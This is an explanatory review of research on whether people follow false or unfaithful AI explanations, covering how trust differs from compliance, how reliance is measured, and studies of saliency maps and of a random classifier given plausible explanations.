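# Whether people comply with false explanations from AI systems, and how that differs from uncritical trust

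## What is a false AI explanation, and what does it mean to comply with one?

Many AI systems give a reason along with their answer. A program that reads medical scans may highlight the area that supposedly decided its diagnosis, and a chatbot may write out an argument. These reasons can be false, and people sometimes act on them. Researchers in psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have studied how often this happens, and whether the people who were misled had accepted the reason without checking it or had checked it and still been misled.

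Suppose a mail program puts a banner over a message that appears to come from the user's bank. The banner reads "Probable fraud", and underneath, "The sender's address does not belong to your bank". The verdict of fraud is the program's advice, and the line about the address is the explanation it displays to support that advice. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the American defence research agency DARPA, uses the same distinction between the conclusion an AI reaches and the explanation the user then needs.

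Because advice and explanation are separate, either can be wrong while the other is right.

| Advice | Explanation | The message | What a careful user does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | A fraud, sent from a stranger's address | Confirms the address, looks for another sign of fraud, deletes the message |
| Right | Wrong | A fraud with a forged sender line that shows the bank's real address; the link leads to a copy of the bank's site | Drops the reason but not the suspicion, examines the link, deletes the message |
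| Wrong | Right | A genuine notice that the bank sends through an outside mailing firm | Grants the fact about the address, asks whether it proves fraud, calls the bank, keeps the message |
| Wrong | Wrong | A genuine notice from a new address of the bank's, missing from the program's list | Drops the reason, examines the rest of the message, keeps it |

A user who checks only the address cannot tell whether the verdict is right in any of these cases. A message that shows the bank's own address may still be a fraud with a forged sender line, and an unfamiliar address may belong to a mailing firm that works for the bank. Checking the address can show whether the explanation is true, but to judge the verdict she needs evidence that the explanation does not mention. A false explanation is a reason to trust the program somewhat less, but it is weak evidence that the verdict is also wrong.

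Correct advice with a wrong explanation is the least intuitive of these combinations. The explanation matters here when the user has to do more than accept the answer, such as find the fault or repair it. In experiments on chocolate inspection, for example, the AI's verdict on an image is correct, but the highlight meant to explain it marks an irrelevant part of the image.

### False, unfaithful and empty explanations

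"The sender's address does not belong to your bank" is a statement about the message, and it is false if the address does belong to the bank. Most people would also take it to mean that the program reached its verdict because of the address. That can be false even if the statement about the message is true. The verdict may come from a statistical model that used the message's wording and arrival time, while a separate component selected the address as a presentable reason. In that case, the explanation is unfaithful to the program's computation.

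An explanation can also describe the program's computation accurately but be false about the world. This happens if the mismatch did trigger the warning but the program's list of bank addresses is out of date.

This gap between explanation and computation comes partly from newer methods. Mueller and colleagues recount that the explainable systems of the 1970s and 1980s were largely designed to describe their own internal goals and strategies, which they could do because they used explicit rules. A person can also follow a simple statistical model such as logistic regression and defend its results to others. Neither is possible with deep neural networks, so the explanation has to come from an additional procedure, which isn't guaranteed to reflect what the network did.

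The user can look up whether the address belongs to the bank, but she can't learn from reading the message whether the model used the address. So it would be odd to blame her for not noticing that an explanation was unfaithful. If she didn't notice that it was false about the message, we can at least ask whether she looked.

A coloured patch on an image can mean "the flaw is here" or "the model's verdict depended on this area". A patch over an irrelevant area may be false in the first sense and accurate in the second. An engineer debugging the model needs to know what the verdict depended on. But a person on an inspection line needs to find the flaw and will probably read the patch as marking it, so even a patch that accurately shows what the model relied on can mislead her.

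Some explanations are empty. "This message shows features typical of suspicious messages" is phrased as a reason but only repeats the verdict. It is hard to call false, and it gives the reader nothing to check. Mueller and colleagues accept persuasion as one goal of explanation, but say it should result from understanding how the AI works and what mistakes it can make. An empty explanation cannot meet that condition. If people accept the advice more readily because of it, they are responding merely to being given a reason.

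### Accepting, believing, searching

People can comply with a false AI explanation in ways that do not always occur together. The simplest is to follow the AI's advice, for example by deleting a message it flags as a scam. A user may do this without believing the explanation, because she has seen the same scam before.

A user may also believe an explanation without following the advice it supports. Suppose a program advises a user to delete a message because the sender's address is not her bank's. She believes this but keeps the message because she knows that the bank employs a mailing firm. If the program was wrong about the address, she now holds a false belief that she got from the explanation.

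She may also check only the evidence the explanation points to and ignore the rest, which is narrow checking. Suppose the message is a fraud with a forged sender line. The banner mentions the address, so she checks it and sees that it is the bank's own. She concludes that the program has made a mistake, opens the link and types in her password. She rejected the advice and correctly found the explanation to be false, but the explanation still harmed her, because it determined where she looked. A researcher who counted only decisions would record her as having resisted the AI.

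### Trust is an attitude, compliance is behaviour

Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that later work on automation and AI often takes as its starting point, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent may be a machine or a person. The review treats acting on a machine's output as behaviour and advises against calling it trust, so a person who deletes the message does not necessarily "trust" the program.

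Lee and See report that another definition of trust is the most widely used. It describes trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, which is an intention. Some researchers instead treat trust as the resulting action or state of risk. To distinguish these definitions, Lee and See use a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances permit. They class trust as an attitude because other factors, such as workload and a person's confidence in her own skill, also affect what she does. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but still work by hand because switching it on takes more time than she has.

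Defining trust and compliance separately also makes it possible to ask whether people comply for reasons other than trust. If trust simply meant acting on the advice, every act of compliance would show trust by definition.

In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research on automation and found that people's reported trust did not always match their behaviour. Some people reported high trust but chose manual control, while others reported low trust but relied on a poor system anyway, particularly under a heavy workload. The researchers concluded that no level of trust corresponds to one pattern of behaviour, and they recommend studying the behaviour directly, in terms that imply no psychological cause. This is sensible but hard to do. Their own account of over-compliance has people accepting all of a system's suggestions "without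 confirming their validity", and a decision does not show whether the person confirmed the suggestion before making it.

Uncritical trust, or blind trust, means accepting advice or an explanation without checking it, although a check was possible. It differs from overtrust, which Lee and See define as trust that exceeds what the system can do. A person can overtrust a system even if she checks it every time, and she can skip the check on a system that deserves nearly all the trust she gives it.

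### An older meaning of compliance and reliance

In human factors, "compliance" has a narrower meaning that comes from research on alarms. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is refraining from action while the alarm is silent. A driver complies with a collision warning by braking when it sounds, and relies on it if they stop watching the road because it hasn't sounded.

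In principle, compliance (acting on an alarm) should depend on how often alarms are true, and reliance (relaxing when the alarm is silent) should depend on how often the system misses something. In practice, people do not keep the two separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students steer a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures, some of them with the help of an alarm. One group's alarm missed no failures but went off falsely in 32 of 80 trials. These students agreed with 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, so they were not obeying every alert. Their steering also suffered on trials in which the alarm stayed silent. Dixon and colleagues take this as a sign that the students kept checking the gauge, though they had no need to with this alarm, so false alarms had reduced reliance as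 well as compliance.

*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) found the same lopsidedness with a task closer to AI advice. Sixty students saw a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat", then had two seconds to look for the digit 3 in a blurred picture. When the researchers changed how often the green cues were correct, the students' response to red cues stayed the same. When the researchers lowered the accuracy of the red cues to 75%, students stopped using the green cues to judge a picture safe, although 90% of the green cues were still correct. The students complied too little, since they would have scored better overall if they had followed the cues every time.

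The green cue shows why the alarm vocabulary fits AI systems badly. Meyer's scheme counts going along with "no threat" as reliance, as if the system had been silent, even though the student saw a verdict. AI systems mostly give a verdict on every case, so AI research uses "reliance" for depending on the output in general. For example, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, gave 260 people online a simulated hiring algorithm that scored job applicants, and measured reliance by how few of the scores they changed. Participants changed more scores when the algorithm was biased, though about 60% of those who saw the biased version did not report a bias when asked. An unchanged score may come from someone who examined the application and agreed, or from someone who never opened it. "Overreliance", the share of wrong advice that people accept, also doesn't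 show whether they examined the case first.

Compliance with an explanation is broader than Meyer's compliance because it includes beliefs and searches as well as decisions. Like Meyer's term, it refers to what people do, whatever the cause.

### Automation bias and complacency

Two further terms are meant to name a cause. One is automation bias, which Mosier and colleagues, quoted by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, define as the tendency to use a machine's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, such as deleting the bank's genuine notice because of the banner. It also leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, such as falling for a fraud that carried no banner.

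Wrong advice can cause many errors of commission. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with simulated suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were categories without explanations, so the study doesn't measure what a false explanation would add. The percentages also don't show whether the radiologists examined the images less carefully or examined them as usual but saw what the suggestion had led them to expect.

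Complacency is failing to monitor a system often enough, so that performance suffers. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, treat it as mainly a matter of attention. Complacency is related to trust but distinct from it, because a person with too much to do may stop watching a system she does not trust. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, also found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. Attending to those tasks instead may even be rational if the system hardly ever fails.

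The line between automation bias and complacency is not firm. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, while Merritt and colleagues list both sorts of error under complacency. Merritt and colleagues also raise a problem that matters more for false explanations. Some researchers hold that one can infer complacency only after an error has occurred, which is circular because the error is then the evidence for the complacency that is supposed to explain it. The alternative is to compare how often people monitor the system with how often they should, which requires a measure of monitoring that does not depend on the outcome.

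It is still uncertain how far this applies to chatbots. *Black Box Warning*, a viewpoint article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, predicts that automation bias will lead doctors to overlook invented content. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes the bias worse, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

### Three routes to the same wrong decision

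Suppose the bank writes from its new address, the program displays its warning with the false reason, and three customers delete the message. The first saw the warning and deleted the message without checking anything. The second looked at the address, did not recognise it, took that as confirming the explanation, and checked no further. The third found the address listed on the bank's website and saw that the links were in order, but decided that the program must have detected something she could not see.

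The mail server records three deletions, but only the first customer trusted uncritically. The second checked too narrowly, and the third had all the evidence she needed but was persuaded to go against it. A warning to "always check" would be new advice for the first customer, but it would not help the third.

Averages over many decisions give only limited evidence of why people follow an AI's advice. In the second experiment of *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an automated aid's recommended manoeuvres in 75.3% of the trials where the aid was right and 56.6% of those where it was wrong. *Transparent systems, opaque results* concludes that participants were not simply following blindly, and the gap suggests that some of them noticed some of the errors (the first experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it was too small to be statistically significant).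 However, the averages give little indication of whether the wrong recommendations were followed by a few people who never checked or by many who checked and were mistaken.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that in human-factors research, people who verify less, for instance by opening fewer drug references, make more errors of commission. This is consistent with uncritical trust. But the article also cites participants who followed wrong advice after opening enough information to see that it was wrong, an effect it calls "looking-but-not-seeing". The term implies that they didn't take in the information. They may instead have understood it but given the machine's advice more weight, and a log of opened pages would be the same in either case.

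## How can people's decisions show that an explanation misled them?

Suppose a thousand customers receive the genuine notice from the bank's new address, under the banner that calls it a fraud and gives the false reason, and four hundred delete it. The explanation may not have misled all four hundred. Some would have thought the notice was a fraud without any banner, and others would have deleted it because of the verdict alone. To find out how many deletions the explanation caused, researchers need to know what the same or similar people would have done without the explanation.

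### What each comparison rules out

In the most common design, people judge a case alone, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. This design comes from research on human advisers, where it is called the judge-advisor system. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the main reason for collecting the first answer in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether the AI's advice caused a mistake or the person would have made the same mistake alone.

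Counting only people's final answers can greatly overstate compliance. In *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, a master's thesis on explainable AI (XAI), Yao (2026) had 70 people judge 25 short news items as true or fake, before and after they saw a fake-news classifier's verdict. In one condition, the screen also highlighted the words that had pushed the classifier towards its verdict. The classifier was wrong in 140 of the trials with these highlights, and in 86 of them the participant's final answer was the same wrong answer. Participants had already given that answer before seeing the classifier's verdict in 40 of those 86 trials, and switched to it in only 46.

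The first answer does not show what moved the other 46. For that, Yao had an advice-only condition, in which people saw the verdict without highlights. There, 45 of 140 answers moved to the wrong verdict, almost exactly as many. Without this comparison, it would have been easy to credit the highlights with an effect that the verdict had by itself. (The study is too small to exclude a moderate effect of the highlights in either direction.)

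A condition without AI shows how often people change their answers simply because someone asks them again. Some of these changes will happen to agree with the AI and could be mistaken for its influence. Changes without AI were rare in Yao's study, where people changed 11 of 350 answers when they reconsidered an item without AI, compared with 278 of 1,400 when they saw advice. The same condition helps interpret the 40 answers that were wrong from the start. The AI's agreement might have stopped people from correcting them, but it probably prevented very few corrections, because people without AI corrected only 4 of their 90 wrong first answers.

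None of these conditions shows whether it mattered that an explanation was false, because people may accept advice more readily with any explanation, good or bad. The experiment also needs the same advice with a different explanation. Lai and Tan made this kind of comparison in an experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, which *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed. Some participants saw the AI's verdict with a heatmap placed at random over the words of the review. They accepted the advice more often than people who saw only the verdict, but less often than people who saw the real heatmap. Part of the real heatmap's effect therefore came from the mere presence of a heatmap.

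Another drawback of asking for a first answer is that it makes people think about the case before they know the AI's view. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) lists this step among the techniques other researchers have used to reduce overreliance. Experiments with a first answer may therefore find less compliance than occurs in ordinary use, where the AI's answer usually appears at once. If so, the problem affects most of the field, since 20 of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) asked for a first answer.

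For data without first answers, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead infers acceptance from the difference between the decisions of people with advice and those of people without AI. Suppose 40% of the unaided group choose a certain wrong answer, and 70% choose it when the AI recommends it. The difference is 30 percentage points, half of the 60% who could have moved. This is only the net movement. If the advice attracts some people to an answer and puts others off it, the two effects partly cancel, and we cannot tell from the comparison who moved.

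### Measures of following and resisting

Researchers summarise these decisions with several rates, which differ mainly in what they divide by. Schemmer and colleagues introduced relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which take into account a person's first answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, a study of large language models (LLMs), define false trust as the share of the answers people judge correct that are wrong. Yao's counts for the condition with highlights are detailed enough to calculate all of these rates.

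| Measure | What it counts | Out of | Yao's condition with highlights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch rate | Final answers that differ from the first answer | All answers | 73 of 350 (21%) |
| Overreliance | Final answers that agree with wrong advice | All cases with wrong advice | 86 of 140 (61%) |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers changed to follow right advice | Cases with a wrong first answer and right advice | 27 of 46 (59%) |
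| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept despite wrong advice | Cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | 54 of 100 (54%) |
| False trust | Accepted advice that is wrong | All accepted advice | 86 of 277 (31%) |

The switch rate shows that advice affected people's decisions, but not whether it improved them. Here, 27 of the 73 switches corrected a mistake and 46 created one.

Overreliance includes the 40 cases in which people had already made the AI's mistake before seeing its advice. Relative self-reliance leaves these out, because researchers can't observe reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. Subtracting relative self-reliance from 100% shows that wrong advice overturned 46% of right first answers. Schemmer and colleagues use "over-reliance" only for these overturned answers, so two studies can report different "overreliance" figures for identical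 behaviour.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance should be reported together, because a person can score 100% on the first by always following the AI and 100% on the second by never following it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. With only one of these measures, the examples would have seemed either simply helpful or simply harmful.

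Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 199 people, who each classified 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% when the AI's advice came with highlighted words and 29.6% when it came alone. Relative self-reliance was 69.5% with highlighting and 71.9% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people did not simply follow the AI more often, since this would have significantly reduced their self-reliance as well. The data don't support a conclusion that strong, because each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, so self-reliance could have fallen by as much as AI reliance rose.

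All these measures except the switch rate depend on whether the advice was correct, but none depends on whether the explanation was true. A person who follows correct advice for a false reason therefore counts as a success. Raees and Papangelis mention an extension by Morrison and colleagues that treats the explanation's correctness separately. When the advice is always correct and only the explanation is false, as with misplaced highlights, researchers need another task that a false explanation can make people do worse at, such as finding the flaw.

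### One hundred pieces of advice

Overreliance and false trust are easy to confuse because both concern wrong advice that people accepted. Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people accepted, P(accepted | wrong), while false trust is the share of accepted advice that was wrong, P(wrong | accepted).

In a hypothetical example, an AI gives advice on 100 questions with two possible answers each. The advice is right for 70 and wrong for 30. One group sees only the advice, and a similar group also sees explanations.

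| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted, of 70 | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong advice accepted, of 30 | 15 | 21 |
| Overreliance | 15 of 30 (50%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| False trust | 15 of 71 (21%) | 21 of 84 (25%) |
| Correct decisions | 56 + 15 = 71 | 63 + 9 = 72 |

A decision is correct if the person accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. The explanations raised overreliance by 20 percentage points and false trust by only 4. People still made one more correct decision, because they accepted seven more pieces of right advice and six more pieces of wrong advice.

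The six extra wrong acceptances are also a net figure. For example, the explanations may have caused nine wrong acceptances and prevented three others, and a comparison between groups cannot show which decisions these were.

False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If half the advice had been wrong and people had accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, overreliance would still be 50% and 70%, but false trust would be 38% and 44%. Laboratory rates of false trust are therefore hard to apply elsewhere, because researchers often include many wrong answers to have enough errors to study. Yao used 10 wrong verdicts out of 25, and Schemmer and colleagues and Palod and colleagues made half of the advice wrong. People who used the same systems on ordinary cases would meet fewer errors, so less of the advice they accepted would be false.

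The two measures can move in opposite directions. If the explanations had led people to accept all 70 pieces of right advice and 17 pieces of wrong advice, overreliance would have risen to 57% while false trust fell to 20%. Palod and colleagues observed such a split with explanations that argued only for the AI's answer.

The number of correct decisions is also not enough to show whether the explanations helped, because it treats all errors as equally bad. Without explanations, people rejected 14 pieces of right advice and accepted 15 pieces of wrong advice. With explanations, they rejected 7 pieces of right advice and accepted 21 pieces of wrong advice. If accepting wrong advice does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as rejecting right advice, people were better off without the explanations. For example, typing a password into a fraudulent site because a mail program called the message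 safe is usually much worse than ignoring a correct "safe" verdict and calling the bank.

### Readier to accept, or worse at telling right from wrong?

An explanation may lead people to accept more wrong advice by making errors harder to recognise, or by making people readier to accept any advice, right or wrong. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. *Beyond AI advice* applies it by treating accepted right advice as a hit and accepted wrong advice as a false alarm.

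The theory assumes that a person accepts advice if it looks convincing enough to pass some threshold. Right advice looks more convincing than wrong advice on average, but each kind varies along a normal curve, and the two curves overlap. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written d′, as the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. A person with a sensitivity of zero cannot tell right advice from wrong. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is zero if she favours neither accepting nor rejecting, and negative if she leans towards accepting.

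Both follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. In the invented example, people without explanations accepted 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. Their sensitivity was 0.84 − 0 = 0.84, and their criterion was −0.42. With explanations, the rates were 90% and 70%, so sensitivity was 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76 and the criterion was −0.90.

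So the explanations mainly made people more willing to accept. The small loss of sensitivity could easily be chance, because its standard error would be about 0.43, five times the loss, if the decisions were independent of each other. The criterion moved by 0.48, with a standard error of about 0.21.

Accepting advice more readily made sense here, provided that both kinds of error were equally bad. Most of the advice was right, so a person with a sensitivity of 0.84 would do best with a criterion of about −1.0, which would give her about 73 correct decisions. The explanations moved people closer to that criterion, so their results improved slightly even though they had become no better at recognising errors.

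*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result from a real experiment. Plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

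If someone accepts every piece of wrong advice, F is 1 and z(F) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which used signal detection to study whether people recognise AI teammates, avoids this by adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11. The signal detection formulas also assume that the two curves are equally wide, which can't be tested with a single pair of rates. If their widths differ, a change in threshold alone can look like a change in sensitivity.

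Guo and colleagues separate relying too much from failing to tell good advice from bad in another way, using decision theory. They look at cases where a person's own first answer differs from the AI's, and compare her score with three others:

- the score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the same information, which is the upper benchmark;
- the better of the two scores she would get by always following the AI or always following herself, which is the baseline;
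- the best score she could get while following the AI exactly as often as she did.

The reliance loss is the gap between the upper benchmark and the last of these scores, and it comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The discrimination loss is the gap between that last score and her actual score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the upper benchmark and the baseline.

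Suppose that people in the invented example had at first disagreed with all 100 pieces of advice, and that a perfect reader could have answered every question correctly. The benchmark is then 100, and the baseline, always following the AI, is 70. Without explanations, people accepted 71 pieces of advice. Their best possible score with 71 acceptances was 99, which they would have reached by accepting all 70 correct pieces and one wrong one. Their reliance loss is therefore 1/30, or 3%, and their discrimination loss is 28/30, or 93%. With explanations, they accepted 84 pieces, for which the best possible score is 86, and both losses are 14/30, or 47%.

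By this calculation, the explanations made people rely on the AI far too much, but signal detection analysis puts them near their best threshold. The results differ because the calculation compares people with a perfect reader, who would know which 30 pieces of advice to reject and have no reason to accept 84. Signal detection takes into account how well people can tell right advice from wrong, and someone who can barely recognise wrong advice does well to accept most of it. Whether people "relied too much" therefore depends on how much they could have found out about each case.

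Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had not improved performance because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would hardly have helped. Their main calculation probably exaggerates this discrimination loss, because it treats every case as unique and so lets the ideal decision-maker know each right answer. However, they report the same conclusions with a less demanding benchmark.

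### Why not ask people whether they trust the AI?

A questionnaire is much easier to run than these designs, and many studies include one. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants at the end how far they agreed with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." The average answer on a seven-point scale was almost the same without highlights (4.45) as with them (4.40), although the highlights had changed how often people gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one. In an experiment by He and colleagues, 249 people answered logic questions, and a tutorial on their own mistakes and the AI's had no effect on reported trust. Yet people who had underestimated their own performance relied on the AI less appropriately after the tutorial.

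Reported trust has some connection with behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a scale of trust and willingness to rely on the AI followed its advice more often (r = 0.425), but the scores accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed it.

Even if the correlation were much stronger, a questionnaire would not measure whether people were misled. They give one rating at the end for all cases together, so it cannot show whether a false explanation misled them in a particular case. A person who has been misled also does not know it, so she has no reason to report less trust. Questionnaires remain useful for studying trust itself.

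### What decisions cannot show about checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) cites a common definition of appropriate reliance, in which people agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. By this definition, someone who accepts correct advice without reading the case has relied on it appropriately. The formulas above have the same limitation because they use only the answers and whether they were correct.

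In the invented example, the group with explanations accepted 90% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. Perhaps seven out of ten people accepted everything without reading it, while the other three checked every case and rejected all the wrong advice and a third of the right advice. Or perhaps everyone checked every case, but looked only at what the explanation mentioned, which usually seemed to fit. Only the first possibility involves uncritical trust, but both produce 63 acceptances of right advice and 21 of wrong advice, and therefore the same overreliance, false trust, sensitivity and criterion.

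Results for each person would help separate these two groups, since the first would contain many people who accepted everything. But a person who accepts everything may still have examined each case and found the AI's reasons persuasive. A sensitivity above zero shows that people had some information about which advice was wrong, but it doesn't prove that they checked the advice, because they may have already known the answer.

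Palod and colleagues chose science and mathematics problems that their participants were unlikely to be able to solve, so that the answers would be hard to verify. A participant who accepted a wrong answer complied with the AI, but this was not uncritical trust if she had no way to check it. The same choice could reflect uncritical trust in a customer who could have looked up the bank's address in a minute, but the choice alone does not show whether she looked. Models of decision time also include how long each answer took.

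## Do people follow false explanations of image and data classifications?

Experiments with images, health records and job applications have produced conflicting results. In some, people were more likely to adopt a system's guesses when given a plausible reason. In others, an invented reason made no measurable difference, or a poor one made people more cautious. The results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish wrong advice from wrong explanations and consider how much participants could check for themselves.

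### Highlights on images

The usual explanation for an image classifier's output is a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that supposedly contributed most to the classification. The map may be unfaithful, highlighting parts that mattered little, and even a faithful map shows only which parts mattered. If it highlights a bird's head, for example, users can't tell whether the classification depended on the colour of the feathers or the shape of the beak.

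*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which had a comparison condition without an explanation. Of these 47, 26 (55.3%) found that the maps helped people's performance, 33 (70.2%) found no effect and 14 (29.8%) found that they harmed it. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many studies found different effects in different conditions. They don't measure the size of the effects, since a study with a general benefit and harm in a single condition counts once under each heading. Müller set no minimum standard of quality, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of performance, so some of these effects may be due to chance.

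Several of the studies found that saliency maps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate, and in some, people repeated the AI's mistakes. In Cau and colleagues' (2023) study, however, participants with maps agreed more often with predictions that had low confidence scores and less often with predictions that had high ones. If the maps had simply made people readier to accept advice, agreement would have risen for both.

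Most of these results concern wrong advice with a supporting explanation. The review includes only real classifiers and real saliency methods, so when the AI was wrong, the saliency map may have accurately shown which part of the image caused the error.

### Why maps expose errors in some tasks and hide them in others

Müller attributes much of the variation to the participants' task. In AI-focused tasks, participants judged the AI, for example by predicting its output or saying whether they would recommend the AI for sale, and the maps helped mostly when the AI's prediction was wrong. In image-focused tasks, participants judged the image, for example by deciding whether a scan showed a disease, and the maps helped only when the AI's prediction was right.

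The reversal makes sense because the two tasks require different information. A network that recognises wolves by the snow around them might label a dog in the snow as a wolf. If the map highlights the snow, someone testing the network learns why it failed and when it will fail again. The snow doesn't help someone who only has to name the animal, and if she can't tell dogs from wolves, the highlighting may even make the wrong label look well founded. When the network is right for a good reason, the map can show her the feature that distinguishes the two animals, but the tester learns little that they wouldn't have assumed anyway.

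Yang and colleagues, whose work Müller discusses, suggest another reason why maps help testers with errors. People tend to assume that an image they find easy to classify is also easy for the AI, and a map that marks an irrelevant area corrects this assumption. In the team's experiments, maps helped most when the AI had misclassified something familiar.

Sayres and colleagues (2019) found that maps of medical images improved physicians' diagnoses only when the disease was present. On images of healthy patients, the maps led physicians to diagnose a disease that wasn't there. A plausible reason is that a map colours some area of every image, and a physician looking for disease may take the colour as a sign of it.

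Maps also help testers find an error only if it shows in the location they highlight. Colin and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict how a network that often confused two similar species of fox would classify images. The maps did not help, presumably because they looked almost the same for right and wrong predictions. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) gave people several kinds of defective classifier and asked how strongly they would recommend each. Maps made people more critical of a classifier that relied on a coincidental feature, such as a background, but not of one trained on wrong labels or one whose weights had been reset. In those last two cases, participants tended to ignore the maps and judge by the predicted labels.

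Müller found little evidence that poor saliency maps do more harm than good ones. When Chu and colleagues (2020) asked people to estimate the age of a face with an AI's help, participants were equally accurate with normal and distorted maps. In a study by Maehigashi and colleagues (2023), well-placed maps did more harm, because they led people to agree with the AI whether or not it was correct.

The position of a highlight can still matter. A map cannot tell people what wrinkles imply about age, wherever its highlights are. But when the task is to find something, a highlight in the wrong place can make people perform worse, as it did in the chocolate inspection experiments (which Müller's review excluded because they used a simulated AI). Puri and colleagues (2019) used a real chess AI and showed experienced players maps from three methods. One method improved their choice of moves, while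 the other two, which marked too few or too many positions, made it worse. When a map left out important information, players tended to miss it too. That would fit narrow checking, although the moves alone do not show where the players looked.

### Wrong advice with a plausible explanation

A sentence containing a statistic makes a more definite claim than a saliency map, which leaves a lot open to interpretation. The sentence can sound convincing even when the system has no basis for its output.

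Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, tested this with 162 people and a fictitious system called SAL3. Participants read data and predicted whether a patient had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day or whether a water source was safe to drink. They then saw SAL3's prediction and could keep or change their own. SAL3 was a random classifier, and the researchers selected the cases so that half of its predictions were right. One group saw only the predictions, and the other also saw explanations.

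A second program wrote the explanations after SAL3 had made its random choice. It searched the data for similar cases and calculated what share had the outcome SAL3 had predicted. If the share was at least 60%, the explanation quoted it. For example, it might say that a person has a low risk of stroke because 86% of people with similar values have a low risk too. A share below 60% gave the prediction little or no support, so the program left it out and listed features that would supposedly have changed the prediction if their values had been different. The figures were genuine, but the explanations were false about how SAL3 had reached its prediction.

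Participants' first answers differed from SAL3's in 473 cases. In these cases, the odds of switching to SAL3's answer were 2.18 times as high with explanations as without them. According to the researchers' statistical model, this corresponds to a rise in the probability of switching from about 37% to 56% for a typical participant, averaged over the levels of confidence. The estimate is imprecise because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.04 to 4.56, so the true effect could be very small or about twice as large as estimated.

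People's confidence in their first answer affected whether they switched more than the explanation did. Participants who had no confidence in their answer switched in about 71% of cases without an explanation and 87% with one. For those who were fully confident, the figures were about 10% and 14%. The gap was largest among people who were "fairly confident", with less than 25% switching without an explanation and more than 50% with one. However, the effect of explanations did not differ significantly between levels of confidence, so this gap may be partly due to chance.

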